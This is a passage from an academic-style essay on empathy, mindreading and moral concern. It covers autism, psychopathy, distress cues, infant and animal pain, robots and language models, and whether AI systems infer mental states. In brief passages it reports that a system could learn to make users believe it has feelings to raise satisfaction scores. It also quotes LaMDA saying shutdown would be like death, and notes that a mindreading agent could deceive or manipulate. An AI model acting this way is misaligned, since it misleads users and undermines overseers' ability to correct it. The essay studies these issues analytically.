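A *double dissociation* occurs when one group has one ability but lacks another, and a second group shows the reverse. Psychologists take it as evidence that the two abilities depend on different mechanisms. Nichols thinks psychopathy and autism show this pattern. On his reading, people with psychopathy can take others' perspectives but have little altruistic motivation, while autistic people have altruistic motivation but find perspective taking difficult. If so, perspective taking is neither necessary nor sufficient for concern.

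One of Nichols's main sources is an experiment that Marian Sigman and her colleagues published in 1992. A parent showed her child how to use a toy hammer and then pretended to hit her own finger. Autistic children looked at the distressed parent less than other children did, but comforted her about as often. This result gives Nichols some support, but few children in any group offered comfort, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

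Evidence about autistic adults is clearer for blame than for comfort. In *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism* (Moran, Young and colleagues, 2011), autistic adults did as well as others on a false-belief task and judged intentional and attempted harm similarly. But they judged accidental harm more harshly than others did, and did not reliably distinguish it from attempted harm. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* suggests that many autistic people pass false-belief tests by reasoning in words, and that they respond physiologically to others' suffering much as other people do. So they may feel for Grace's co-worker but give less weight to Grace's mistake.

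This fits the idea that judging an accident takes more mindreading than caring about the harm does. But the result may not be reliable, since *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments* cites a study that conflicts with it. A harsh judgement also isn't necessarily mistaken, because someone who pours powder into a drink at a chemical factory might reasonably be expected to check what it is first.

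*Alexithymia*, difficulty identifying one's own emotions, complicates comparisons between autistic and non-autistic people because it affects roughly half of autistic people and a much smaller share of others. In 2010, Geoffrey Bird and his colleagues scanned people's brains while someone close to them received painful stimulation. The response in a region involved in feeling pain was weaker in people with more alexithymia, and autism made no difference once the researchers accounted for alexithymia. Some apparent failures of empathy in autism may therefore be effects of alexithymia.

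*Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments* extends this to dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Autistic adults as a group answered much like other people. But people with more alexithymic traits were more willing to sacrifice the one person, apparently because they had weaker empathic concern, while those with more autistic traits were less willing, apparently because they felt greater personal distress. A group average would hide both tendencies, which is a reason for caution about any claim that autistic people have, or lack, empathy.

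Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, made a more basic criticism in 2012. He argued that when an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, the failure belongs to both of them, though researchers had treated it as a deficit in the autistic person. He called this the *double empathy problem*. In 2020, Catherine Crompton and her colleagues had people pass a story along a chain. Chains of autistic people kept as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. A larger experiment in 2025 found no difference between the three kinds of chain. The later result does not support Milton's idea that mixed pairs have special trouble, but neither result fits the view that autistic people are simply bad at communicating.

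Milton's criticism casts doubt on Nichols's claim that autistic people have a "profound" difficulty with perspective taking, because most tests measure how well they understand non-autistic people. The criticism doesn't explain why autistic adults would judge a written story about an accident differently from non-autistic adults.

The evidence from psychopathy is also less clear-cut than Nichols suggests. Harma Meffert and her colleagues (2013) showed offenders with psychopathy films of hands touching or hurting each other. The offenders' brains responded less than other people's when they simply watched, but the difference shrank when the researchers asked them to feel with the people in the films. These offenders may be able to share others' feelings but seldom do so unprompted.

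The double dissociation survives only as a difference of degree. People can understand others well and care little about them, or care a great deal and often misread them. This is enough to cast doubt on the perspective-taking view, but it doesn't help decide between Nichols and Monsó, because both autistic people and people with psychopathy can attribute distress.

### Kennett on reverence for reasons

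In 2002, the philosopher Jeanette Kennett drew a different lesson from the same comparison. She argued against the view, which goes back to David Hume, that moral agency depends on empathy. Psychopathy seems to support that view, since people with psychopathy lack empathy and often behave badly. But Kennett argued that autistic people also have great difficulty with empathy, and many of them are notably conscientious. So a lack of empathy can't be what makes people with psychopathy amoral.

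She proposed that people with psychopathy lack something closer to what Immanuel Kant thought was central to morality, a *reverence for reasons*. A person who has it wants to find out what she ought to do and to do it, and she treats other people's interests as reasons for her too. Suppose an autistic man can't tell from his friend's face when she is tired of hearing about trains. He may ask her, work out a rule about when to stop, and keep to it because he thinks he owes her that. A man with psychopathy may see at once that she is tired and keep talking about trains.

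Kennett's argument works against the claim that moral agency requires skill at imagining others' feelings. It is less convincing if empathy includes being upset by someone's distress, because Blair's evidence suggests that autistic people often are. An autistic man may have trouble noticing that a friend is bored but mind very much once she tells him.

The philosopher Victoria McGeer replied to Kennett that reason alone doesn't explain why he should care about reasons. She suggested that many autistic people have a strong emotional need for order, which makes rules matter to them. Kennett could accept that reverence for reasons involves feeling, as long as the feeling isn't empathy. But then her examples show that people can be moral agents with an unusual combination of emotions, not without any emotions. The people in her examples can also reflect on their duties. Higgins can't, so a moral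 subject like him would need some other source of motivation.

### Whether morality needs empathy at all

The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in 2011 that empathy, meaning sharing another's emotion, is not necessary for moral judgement, moral development or moral motivation. People condemn tax evasion though it has no particular victim to empathise with. They think it wrong for a surgeon to kill one healthy man and use his organs to save five patients, though they could empathise with all five. Prinz thinks that anger, guilt and disgust do much more than empathy to make people condemn wrongs and avoid committing them. People with psychopathy have weak emotions of many kinds, so their failings may come as much from a lack of guilt or fear as from a lack of empathy.

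Heidi Maibom gave another explanation in 2005, arguing that people with psychopathy also have impaired practical reason. They tend to fix their attention on one goal, overlook other considerations, and persist with a plan after it has stopped working. For example, they keep betting in a card game after they have begun to lose. A person who reasons like this will often fail to act on moral requirements, whatever he feels for others. So one can't infer from psychopathy alone that morality depends on empathy.

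Denham (2011), in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, defends a closer connection between judging and responding to other people. She imagines someone with a brain injury who can see lines and colours but can't see what a picture shows. With a long enough rule book, he could often work out correctly from the positions of the lines that a picture shows a tree, but he still wouldn't see the tree. On Denham's view, a person with psychopathy may likewise learn which acts count as cruel without being struck by the cruelty. This would explain how the offenders in the forced-choice test could sort violations so well and still be unmoved by them.

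Denham's comparison makes it plausible that *ordinary* moral understanding grows out of responsiveness to others. It is compatible with the case of Kennett's autistic man, who may also use rules but cares whether he has got them right.

Prinz has good reasons for denying that every moral judgement requires a shared feeling, but he doesn't show that people could do without sympathy. Someone can be furious with the cyclist for hitting the woman and riding off without feeling any of her pain. But if that person didn't mind that she was hurt, it would be hard to say what they were angry about, other than that the cyclist had broken a rule.

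## Who is missed and who is wrongly included when concern follows behaviour

Monsó holds that Higgins is sensitive to distress although he notices only crying. That is true only if crying usually goes with distress, which depends on who he is with. Jane can fake tears, and she can also be distressed without crying.

### What a cue is worth

The figures in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that 2% of the people in a street are distressed. Of those who are distressed, 90% show a certain cue, such as a tight face. So do 5% of the others, perhaps because they are squinting into the sun. Among 1,000 people:

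- 20 are distressed, and 18 of them show the cue.
- 980 are not distressed, and 49 of them show the cue.

That makes 67 people with tight faces, of whom 18 are in distress. A tight face therefore raises the chance of distress from 2% to about 27%, but a passer-by who felt concern at every tight face would still be wrong nearly three times out of four.

The result changes if distress is common, as in a casualty department where half the people are distressed. It changes again if those people try not to make a fuss, so that only 30% of them show the cue:

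| | Distressed, among those who show the cue | Distressed, among those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Street (2% distressed, 90% of them show it) | 27% | 0.2% |
| Casualty department (50% distressed, 90% show it) | 95% | 10% |
| Casualty department where people hide it (50% distressed, 30% show it) | 86% | 42% |

When people hide their distress, a tight face is still good evidence of distress, but a relaxed face is very weak evidence of its absence. Seven in ten sufferers go unnoticed. If a group of sufferers never shows a tight face, even a perfect detector of tight faces will miss all of them.

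So the same mechanism can be reliable in one place and unreliable in another. This helps Monsó to some extent, because a family dog probably meets far more real crying than pretence. Concern also needs to be more accurate when it leads to riskier actions. Asking 67 people whether they are all right does little harm, even if 49 of them are fine, but giving all 67 morphine would be dangerous.

### Suffering without the usual signs

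Some people with severe brain injuries do nothing when a doctor asks them to move a hand, although they understand the request. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for such patients at six centres in several countries. They examined 353 adults at the bedside and recorded their brain activity with functional MRI, EEG or both. During the recordings, they asked the patients to do things such as imagine playing tennis or opening and closing a hand. Of the 241 patients who had not responded to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) showed a response to the instructions in their brain activity.

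These responses are unlikely to be accidents, because a patient had to keep up the task for minutes. Missed responses are much more likely. Among the 112 patients who did visibly follow commands or speak intelligibly, the recordings picked up a response in only 43, so a recording with no detected response is weak evidence that a patient is unaware.

The 25% figure may not hold for all such patients, because the centres did not recruit a random sample and rates at individual centres ranged from 2% to 45%. About half of the sixty also showed some other sign of awareness at the bedside, such as following things with their eyes. Bodien and colleagues tested whether patients could follow instructions, not whether they were suffering. Still, someone who can hold an instruction in mind for several minutes can probably also be frightened or in pain.

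Emotional contagion is a poor guide for a visitor at such a bedside. Sympathy with the patient's situation is a better one, since anyone can see that she is badly injured and cannot move.

Newborn babies cry loudly, yet into the 1980s surgeons operated on many of them with little or no anaesthesia. Doctors feared that anaesthetics would kill frail infants, and many believed that a newborn's nervous system was too immature for pain, so its cries and grimaces were only reflexes. Anaesthetists often gave the baby a muscle relaxant, which kept it still for the surgeon but also stopped it from crying or pulling away. In 1987, Kanwaljeet Anand and his colleagues published a trial in which premature babies having heart surgery received nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant, with or without the strong painkiller fentanyl. The babies not given fentanyl had much larger hormonal stress responses and more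 complications afterwards.

Many animals give signs that humans don't readily recognise. A crab has no face to screw up. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch, in an essay that appears in YFile (2023), describe three signs of pain that researchers look for instead:

- **Wound tending.** The animal nurses and protects an injury until it heals.
- **Trade-offs.** It gives up something it values to avoid a harmful stimulus, but only once the stimulus is severe enough.
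- **Place preference.** It comes to avoid a place where it felt the effects of a harmful stimulus, and to favour one where it can feel the effects of a painkiller.

No single sign is decisive. Andrews and Birch compare the signs to symptoms, each of which makes a diagnosis more likely. Evidence of this kind has changed opinions about octopuses, crabs and lobsters, which UK law now recognises as *sentient*, or capable of feeling. Andrews and Birch say nobody has looked systematically for such evidence in starfish and jellyfish. A person who feels concern only in response to a cry or a grimace will feel none for any of these animals, and can't run the place-preference test without a laboratory.

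### Machines that show distress

Researchers at Imperial College London have built a robotic patient to teach doctors how hard to press during an examination. The robot senses pressure and responds with the pained expression a person might make. Its face shows many of the features that a behaviour reader would classify as distress, but nobody involved thinks it feels pain.

In 2022, the engineer Blake Lemoine leaked his conversations with LaMDA, a Google language model, because he believed it was sentient and needed protection. LaMDA's replies included the statement that being turned off "would be exactly like death for me". Google called his claims unfounded and fired him for breaking its data security rules. A more recent language model also impressed the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins. Conspicuous Cognition Podcast discussed his essay about it, which has the subtitle "Claude appears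 to be conscious".

People can also respond to a machine's signals without believing that it has emotions or is conscious. Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, reports Sherry Turkle's finding that people respond to a robot as a social being when it makes eye contact and follows their movements, even just after someone has explained how it works. Yet if asked, most people say that robot pets have no emotions. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto"* similarly distinguishes the illusion of talking to someone when using a chatbot from the inference that it is conscious. It proposes blocking only the inference, for example by having chatbots step out of character, but adds that the illusion alone could still harm users.

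Andrews and Birch explain why a machine's words are poor evidence of feeling. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of descriptions of fear and pain that other people found believable, so it can produce convincing ones whether or not it feels anything. They call this the *gaming problem*. It doesn't require any intention to deceive, though deception might help a system reach its goals. A system that aims at high satisfaction scores, for example, might learn that users are happier when they believe it has feelings.

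In the street example, a tight face was evidence of distress because distressed people showed it 90% of the time and others only 5%. If gaming raised the others' rate to 90%, the chance that a person with a tight face was distressed would be 2%, the same as before anyone looked. In the same way, if a system without feelings would plead for its life as readily as a system with them, the plea gives us no reason to change our minds. This doesn't show that LaMDA felt nothing. Similarly, if developers train a chatbot to deny having feelings, its denials are no better evidence than the pleas.

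Andrews and Birch imagine asking a machine for a soldering iron advertisement and instead getting a complaint that it is anxious and miserable and wants its user to treat it as a person. They think we should still suspect gaming, partly because their own essay will end up in training data. By contrast, Birch points out in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think* that a scientist studying a mouse need not worry that the animal knows everything humans find persuasive.

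Novelli's *Psychopathic Killer Robots!* proposed a good behavioural test, but this problem quickly undermined it. The test used tasks that people do badly *because* they lack certain feelings. If a machine did such a task reliably well, that would be evidence that it had the feelings. Novelli's example was moral talk, which people with psychopathy often misuse. One offender said that he really cared for his mother and then looked forward to spending the money he had stolen from her. A chat program of the time did no better. When asked what was immoral, it answered "the fact that you have a child".

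Current language models discuss morality fluently, so they would do well on Novelli's test. But they learned from people who have the feelings in question, which explains their fluency just as well as having the feelings themselves would.

Andrews and Birch would look instead for features of a system's internal organisation that it could not copy from human behaviour. Nobody yet knows which features those are. Theories of consciousness rest mainly on evidence from humans, so we can't use them to tell what consciousness requires from what merely accompanies it in us. Andrews and Birch hope that comparing animals in which sentience evolved separately, perhaps including octopuses and insects, will show what these animals have in common. They make an exception for a machine that reproduced an animal's brain neuron by neuron. If it showed the same signs of pain as the animal, they would take the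 possibility of pain seriously.

### Ethical behaviourism

Some philosophers think that behaviour is enough. John Danaher (2020), in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, defends a view that he calls *ethical behaviourism*:

1. If a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being that people agree has significant moral status, it is right to give the robot the same status.
2. Robots can behave in this way.
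3. So it can be right to give robots significant moral status.

Danaher argues that behaviour must be good enough evidence of moral status. He doesn't claim that feelings are nothing but behaviour, and he allows that sentience may be what ultimately gives a being its moral status. But nobody observes another's sentience, so our beliefs about it have to rest on what we can observe, and without behaviour we could not identify anyone's moral status at all. Povinelli and Vonk start from much the same fact but conclude that a chimpanzee's behaviour doesn't show that it thinks about minds. Danaher gives the example of a loving husband of twenty years who turns out to be a silicon-based alien, and argues that it would be cruel to stop treating him as someone who matters.

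On this view, behaviour is sufficient for moral status but not necessary, so a patient who cannot move does not lose her status. Danaher also counts observable brain activity as behaviour, which would include the responses that Bodien and colleagues recorded.

Danaher also has an answer to the worry about fakes. Suppose a friend limps into your office complaining of a sore leg, and the next day you see him running up and down the street. You conclude from this further behaviour that he was pretending. If he had limped everywhere and complained to everyone, you would have had no reason to doubt him. Danaher thinks we should test robots for consistency in the same way.

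The comparison works less well for machines, because consistency is good evidence of a feeling only if it is harder to achieve without the feeling than with it. Keeping up a limp is tiresome, so a friend who is pretending will probably give himself away. But a robot that maps pressure to a pained face can do it all day, and a system trained on enough human data could be consistent across many situations.

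In the most useful reply, Smids argues that when we see a dog scream and shrink from a blow, we infer that it feels pain because this best explains what it does. A robot dog might scream and shrink in the same way. It may feel pain, but a better explanation is that engineers designed it to behave like a dog in pain. Nobody currently knows how to build a robot that feels pain, and this one wouldn't need to feel pain to behave as designed. We also know that it lacks the nerves and brain that dogs share with us. Under Danaher's principle we would set aside all this evidence, and Smids sees no reason to do so.

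Danaher objects that origins can't matter so much, since parents might one day design their children's genes and nobody would deny those children moral status. But Smids claims only that, for this robot, design explains the behaviour better than pain does, which leaves open whether a designed being could feel. His claim seems right for the robot dog and the robotic patient. It is less straightforward for a language model, because engineers don't specify its particular responses. The gaming problem applies there instead, since training on human writing explains the responses even if no engineer planned them.

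Smids also argues that Danaher can't stay neutral about what gives a being its status. A robot animal might look for food like a hamster, roar like a lion when someone hits it, and wag its tail like a dog. No real animal behaves this way, so we have nothing to compare it with. Yet if the robot dog is sentient, this one may be too. To decide which parts of its behaviour matter, we have to say what they are supposed to be signs of.

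Danaher could reply by widening "behaviour" to include a robot's circuits, as he does with brains. His view would then differ little from Smids's. He would still insist that outward behaviour comes first, because scientists learn what a pattern of brain activity means by asking people what they feel. The brain-injury research gives him some support, since the centres first tested their methods on healthy volunteers. But once researchers had established the methods, they trusted them over the behaviour they saw at the bedside.

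*Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* examines ethical behaviourism alongside *ethical relationism*, the view that a being's moral status depends on how people relate to it. Its defenders Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel note that people draw animals into the moral circle by naming them and taking them into their homes. This plausibly describes how concern spreads, but using it to decide who deserves concern would favour a robot pet with a name over a lobster in a tank.

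Danaher thinks it is worse to exclude a being that deserves concern than to include one that doesn't, and he suggests that robots may soon match animals with simple behaviour, such as chickens and mice. Smids answers that wrongly including a robot can also do harm, because people could spend time and money on it that other people need, or even risk their lives to save it. *Dangers on both sides* argues that denying moral status to AI systems that have it could do harm on a greater scale than factory farming, while granting it to systems that don't could derail efforts to make AI safe. As with the morphine, the right amount of caution depends on what we would do next, because refusing ever to switch a robot off might do great harm, while being polite to it would do almost none.

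### Whether mindreading corrects the errors

A mindreader would make many of the same mistakes, because she also has to start from people's behaviour or surroundings. A passer-by who thinks everyone in the street with a tightened face is in distress will be wrong 73% of the time.

A mindreader, unlike a behaviour reader, can consider whether someone's behaviour fails to match what they feel. Researchers looked for hidden awareness in unresponsive patients because they could ask whether it was there. A behaviour reader could make some use of their recordings. Earlier studies found that patients with hidden responses tend to recover faster, so it might learn to predict who will move again. But it could not conclude that a patient is aware *now*, and if she never recovered, it would have no movement to predict.

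Mindreading also causes mistakes, because only a mindreader can dismiss signs of distress as superficial. The doctors who took babies' cries for reflexes made a serious mistake of this kind. A toddler who heard those cries might well have been upset. Lemoine's mistake, if it was one, also depended on mindreading. He was moved because he understood LaMDA's words as a report of fear, whereas Higgins would have ignored the screen. The robotic patient's face is more likely to affect them both.

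Someone who can ask whether a sign is misleading can therefore still get the answer wrong. The belief that newborns felt no pain was a belief about minds, and further evidence, including their stress hormones, counted against it. A mindreader can take such evidence as a reason to change whom she cares about. A behaviour reader would have to be corrected from outside, for instance by a trainer who taught it to respond to different cues.

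## Whether machines infer mental states or match behaviour

Developers already correct many machines in this way, by changing the examples the machines learn from. Some label a face "angry", others estimate what a person prefers, and language models answer questions about what a character in a story believes. All of them produce descriptions that seem to be about minds. A machine could do this by attributing mental states, or merely by learning which descriptions people attach to which behaviour.

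### Emotions in faces and voices

Developers of an emotion-recognition system usually start with thousands of pictures or recordings labelled "anger", "fear" and so on, then adjust the system until its labels match. For AffectNet, a widely used set of photographs from the web, Ali Mollahosseini and his colleagues had people label the faces. When two people labelled the same 36,000 pictures, they agreed on about 61% of them. Voice systems often learn from recordings of actors speaking a sentence in an angry or sad voice.

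Such a system therefore learns to predict which emotion an observer would see in a face, or which emotion an actor was trying to perform. Nobody recorded what the people in the photographs felt. Cuzzolin (2026) notes in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* that developers can't realistically train a machine on people's "true" mental states, because that information isn't available. A system with a perfect score would agree with the observers even where they are wrong.

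In 2019, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed a large body of research on whether people reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion, whether they make it only then, and whether the pattern holds across cultures. On average, adults scowled in only about 30% of cases when they were angry, and people also scowl when they are concentrating or hear a bad joke. Barrett and her colleagues concluded that a machine may detect scowls very well without being able to detect anger.

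Later work supports their main point. In 2021, Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols combined studies of six emotions and found that the full expected expression accompanied the emotion only about 13% of the time, or 23% counting partial expressions. However, Alan Cowen and his colleagues used a neural network to label expressions in six million videos from 144 countries, and found that similar expressions tended to appear in similar situations around the world. This suggests that faces carry some information, but Cowen's group knew only what was happening in the videos, not what the people in them felt.

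Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble gives reasons similar to Barrett's, including doubts about how reliable such systems are and whether they work across cultures. It also mentions the imbalance of power between employers and workers, which would be a reason for a ban even if the systems worked.

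The preamble distinguishes detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, from using it to infer an emotion. A shop could therefore have a camera that counts its cashiers' smiles, but not one that uses the smiles to report which cashiers are happy. This resembles the distinction between reading behaviour and reading minds, except that the legal distinction depends on the system's purpose. A system with no concept of happiness can fall under the ban if its makers sell it as a detector of happiness. The preamble also counts pain as a physical state, not an emotion, so a pain detector falls outside the definition.

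### What choices reveal about preferences

In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a machine a *reward function*, a rule that scores what it does, and the machine learns to behave in ways that score highly. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the machine instead observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), engineers have used this method to predict vehicles' paths and to guide self-driving cars in unfamiliar places.

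The machine has to assume something about how people choose. A common assumption is that they usually take what they value most but make random mistakes. Suppose Ann chooses between two lunches, A and B. Let *d* be how much more she values A than B, and let *β* be how consistently she picks what she values more. The standard formula for the probability that she picks A is:

1 / (1 + e^(−*βd*))

If Ann picks A 73% of the time, *βd* must be about 1, but her choices don't determine *β* or *d* separately. She may have a mild preference and choose carefully (*d* = 0.5, *β* = 2), or have a strong preference and choose carelessly (*d* = 2, *β* = 0.5). The formula fits equally well if both numbers are −1, which would mean that Ann prefers B but tends to pick what she values less. Researchers normally rule out negative values of *β* in advance.

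Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observation alone cannot justify such an assumption. They describe a person as a reward function together with a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. They suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, *any* reward function fits the behaviour if one pairs it with a suitable planner. In the smallest case, Ann always takes A:

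| Hypothesis about Ann | Value of A | Value of B | How she chooses | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 1 | 0 | Takes what she values most | A |
| Systematically mistaken | 0 | 1 | Takes what she values least | B |
| No preference | 0 | 0 | Takes A regardless | Either |

All three hypotheses predict Ann's choice perfectly, but a helper should do opposite things under the first two. If Ann is systematically mistaken, a machine that copies her choice will bring her the worse lunch every day. A machine that tosses a coin will bring the worse lunch half the time, whether Ann is competent or systematically mistaken. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that, whatever the helper does, there is some reward function on which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

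Watching Ann for longer doesn't solve the problem. If she frowns when B arrives, the frown is just more behaviour, and we could suppose that she frowns at what she likes. That supposition is absurd only because of what we already believe about people.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest hypothesis would not reliably identify a person's preferences. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a hypothesis. Reversing both the reward function and the planner turns a description of a competent person into one of a systematically mistaken person, and adds very little to the program. The hypothesis that the person has no preferences is simpler than any realistic account of human wishes and biases, because it only has to list what the person does. Someone could design a programming language in which the true hypothesis is the shortest,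 but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their results hold for any reasonable language.

The logical problem about animals is similar, since there too a rival hypothesis predicts the same behaviour. Povinelli and Vonk ask whether a chimpanzee attributes mental states, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann ask which preferences an observer should attribute to a person. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result gives a reason to distrust the appeal to simplicity in the animal case, because the same reasoning applied to humans favours the hypothesis that they want nothing, which we know is false. The result also shows why a helper can't always avoid questions about minds by sticking to predictions, since a perfect prediction of what Ann will do doesn't determine what would be good for her.

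People understand each other because they share assumptions about what others want and which mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann think machines will need similar assumptions, which they call *normative*. For example, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person who chooses badly at first will improve with practice, which would exclude an Ann who keeps choosing the worse lunch forever. The paper proves that, under this assumption, some methods can learn the person's preferences with guaranteed accuracy in certain settings, and that no such guarantee is possible in others.

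Even if the machine knows how a person plans, some ambiguity remains. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that certain bonuses and penalties cancel out, so adding them to the reward function leaves behaviour unchanged. The machine may also mistake a belief for a preference. A driver who avoids a bridge because she wrongly thinks it is closed looks like a driver who dislikes bridges. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that a learned reward function can reflect beliefs and constraints that the researchers left out. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adds that behaviour doesn't fully determine an agent's picture of the world. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that researchers can't realistically remove all the ambiguity,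 except perhaps in very narrow domains.

A system of this kind comes closer to mindreading than an emotion recogniser does, because it has a separate variable for what a person wants and uses it to predict what she will do. But the programmer supplied that variable, and its value represents a desire only if the programmer's assumptions about people are roughly right.

### Language models and false beliefs

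Nobody builds a place for representing mental states into a language model. The model learns to predict what comes next in a text, and its developers then usually train it further to give useful answers. Michal Kosinski tested several models on forty false-belief tasks, which a research assistant had newly written so that the models could not have memorised them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

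In 2023, Tomer Ullman showed how fragile such success could be. In one classic task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still often answered that she would expect chocolate. The classic tests and their correct answers are also widely available online, so *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that passing one is weak evidence of a model's ability.

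These results concern old models. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a test in which an object is in a red container but a character believes it is in a blue one. Over 1,350 trials, the researchers asked five versions of OpenAI's models how likely the character was to look in each container. GPT-5 gave the blue container a probability of about 100% at all three levels of reasoning effort tested. GPT-4o gave it 43% in one condition and about 77% in others, and GPT-4o-mini gave it only 12–35%. So newer models can do simple false-belief tasks very well, though success on a task this close to the classic one may be weak evidence about less familiar cases.

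### Using a belief after identifying it

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote a harder test. It has 1,147 two-sentence stories in which a character doesn't know something important. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers then asked three questions:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
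- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- If she paid for them, was that reasonable?

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", which might tell a model that beliefs matter. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. The best-known models did much better on the first question than on the others:

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
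| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o scored 15.3% on the third question, far worse than guessing. It made a consistent error, apparently because it judged Mary by what the reader knows. In another story, a woman carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and the question is what her neighbour will do. Even when told to think step by step, GPT-4o answered that the neighbour would keep her distance and call animal control.

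Including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about awareness in the next question raised its score to 96.9% for behaviour and 84.1% for judgement. With the same kind of reminder, GPT-4o reached 82.8% for behaviour but only 42.2% for judgement. The models often had the right answer available but didn't use it unless the prompt drew attention to it.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, examined whether models lack the ability to use beliefs or just don't use it reliably. One of the three fairly small models they tested, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 99.4% for awareness and 28.9% for behaviour. Brief extra training on a related question raised its behaviour score to 37.1%, a reminder raised it to 63.2%, and the two together raised it to 69.7%. Showing the model worked examples instead raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgement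 score from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the model had a general ability to use beliefs that only needed activating, one would expect both scores to rise.

Saxena and colleagues also used a different test, in which characters' mental states change over time, and gave the models a table of the correct mental states. The best of the three still answered only 42.2% of the questions correctly. So these small models had trouble reasoning with mental states even when they didn't have to infer them.

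Gu and colleagues tested the same Llama model on the same stories and got 88.1% for awareness and 54.6% for judgement, so the exact scores evidently depend on how researchers put the questions or score the answers. Models newer than GPT-5 may also do much better. Still, the gap appears in too many models to be an accident of one test. It also matters for helping, because an assistant that identifies Mary as unaware of the mould, but predicts that she will report it, has no reason to warn her.

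Models' judgements of blame also depend on how people tell the story. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers changed the point of view of a description while keeping the underlying conflict the same, and the models' verdicts shifted systematically. Models blamed narrators more when they criticised themselves, and also tended to blame them more when they tried to justify themselves. Some of this is reasonable, since a confession can be evidence, but a change in point of view alone gives much less reason to change a verdict.

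### What would count as mindreading

Saxena and colleagues cite two criteria that François Quesque and Yves Rossetti proposed in 2020 for tests of theory of mind. The test must require the subject to distinguish another's mental state from its own knowledge, and researchers must be able to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations. The story about Mary meets the first criterion, but the second is much harder to meet, for the same reason that experiments on chimpanzees can't easily exclude behaviour reading.

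Formal definitions don't remove this difficulty. Cuzzolin defines machine theory of mind as learning a function that takes an agent in its surroundings and produces a model of that agent. The model takes a description of the surroundings and produces "insights" about the agent, such as what it intends, feels or will do next. A system whose only insights were predictions of behaviour would fit this definition. Cuzzolin excludes such a system by adding principles. One is that the machine should produce many kinds of insight. Another is that it should look for new evidence when it is unsure, as someone might ask a friend who is tapping on the table whether he is bored or worried.

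Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, says that a system has theory of mind to the extent that it has states such as beliefs about others' beliefs. For Ward, whether a system has beliefs depends on whether it is useful to describe it as having them. This makes the question easier to answer, but a description can be useful without explaining how the system works.

Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, call an agent "empathetic" if it models other agents' mental states. This definition describes mindreading, since such an agent need not feel anything. They point out that it could use its understanding to deceive or manipulate others.

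The ordinary definition of mindreading suggests a more demanding standard, which a machine could meet without being conscious. A mindreading machine should have some internal state that stands for what another being believes, wants or feels, separate from its record of how things really are. Different kinds of evidence, such as what Mary saw and what a shop assistant told her, should be able to change this state. The machine should use the state to answer many questions, and if researchers altered the state directly, the answers should change to match.

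### Looking inside the models

Researchers can alter a language model's representation of what a character saw, but they can't do the same to a chimpanzee's idea of what its rival saw. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave models simple stories about two characters. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. If neither can see what the other does, Carla has a belief about the cup but none about the bottle.

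Prakash and colleagues found that the models keep track of such stories in roughly three steps:

1. The model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind, and stores the marks for Carla, the cup and the coffee together.
2. When a question asks what Carla believes is in the cup, the model uses the marks for "Carla" and "cup" to find the mark for the right drink.
3. It then uses that mark to look up the drink itself, and answers "coffee".

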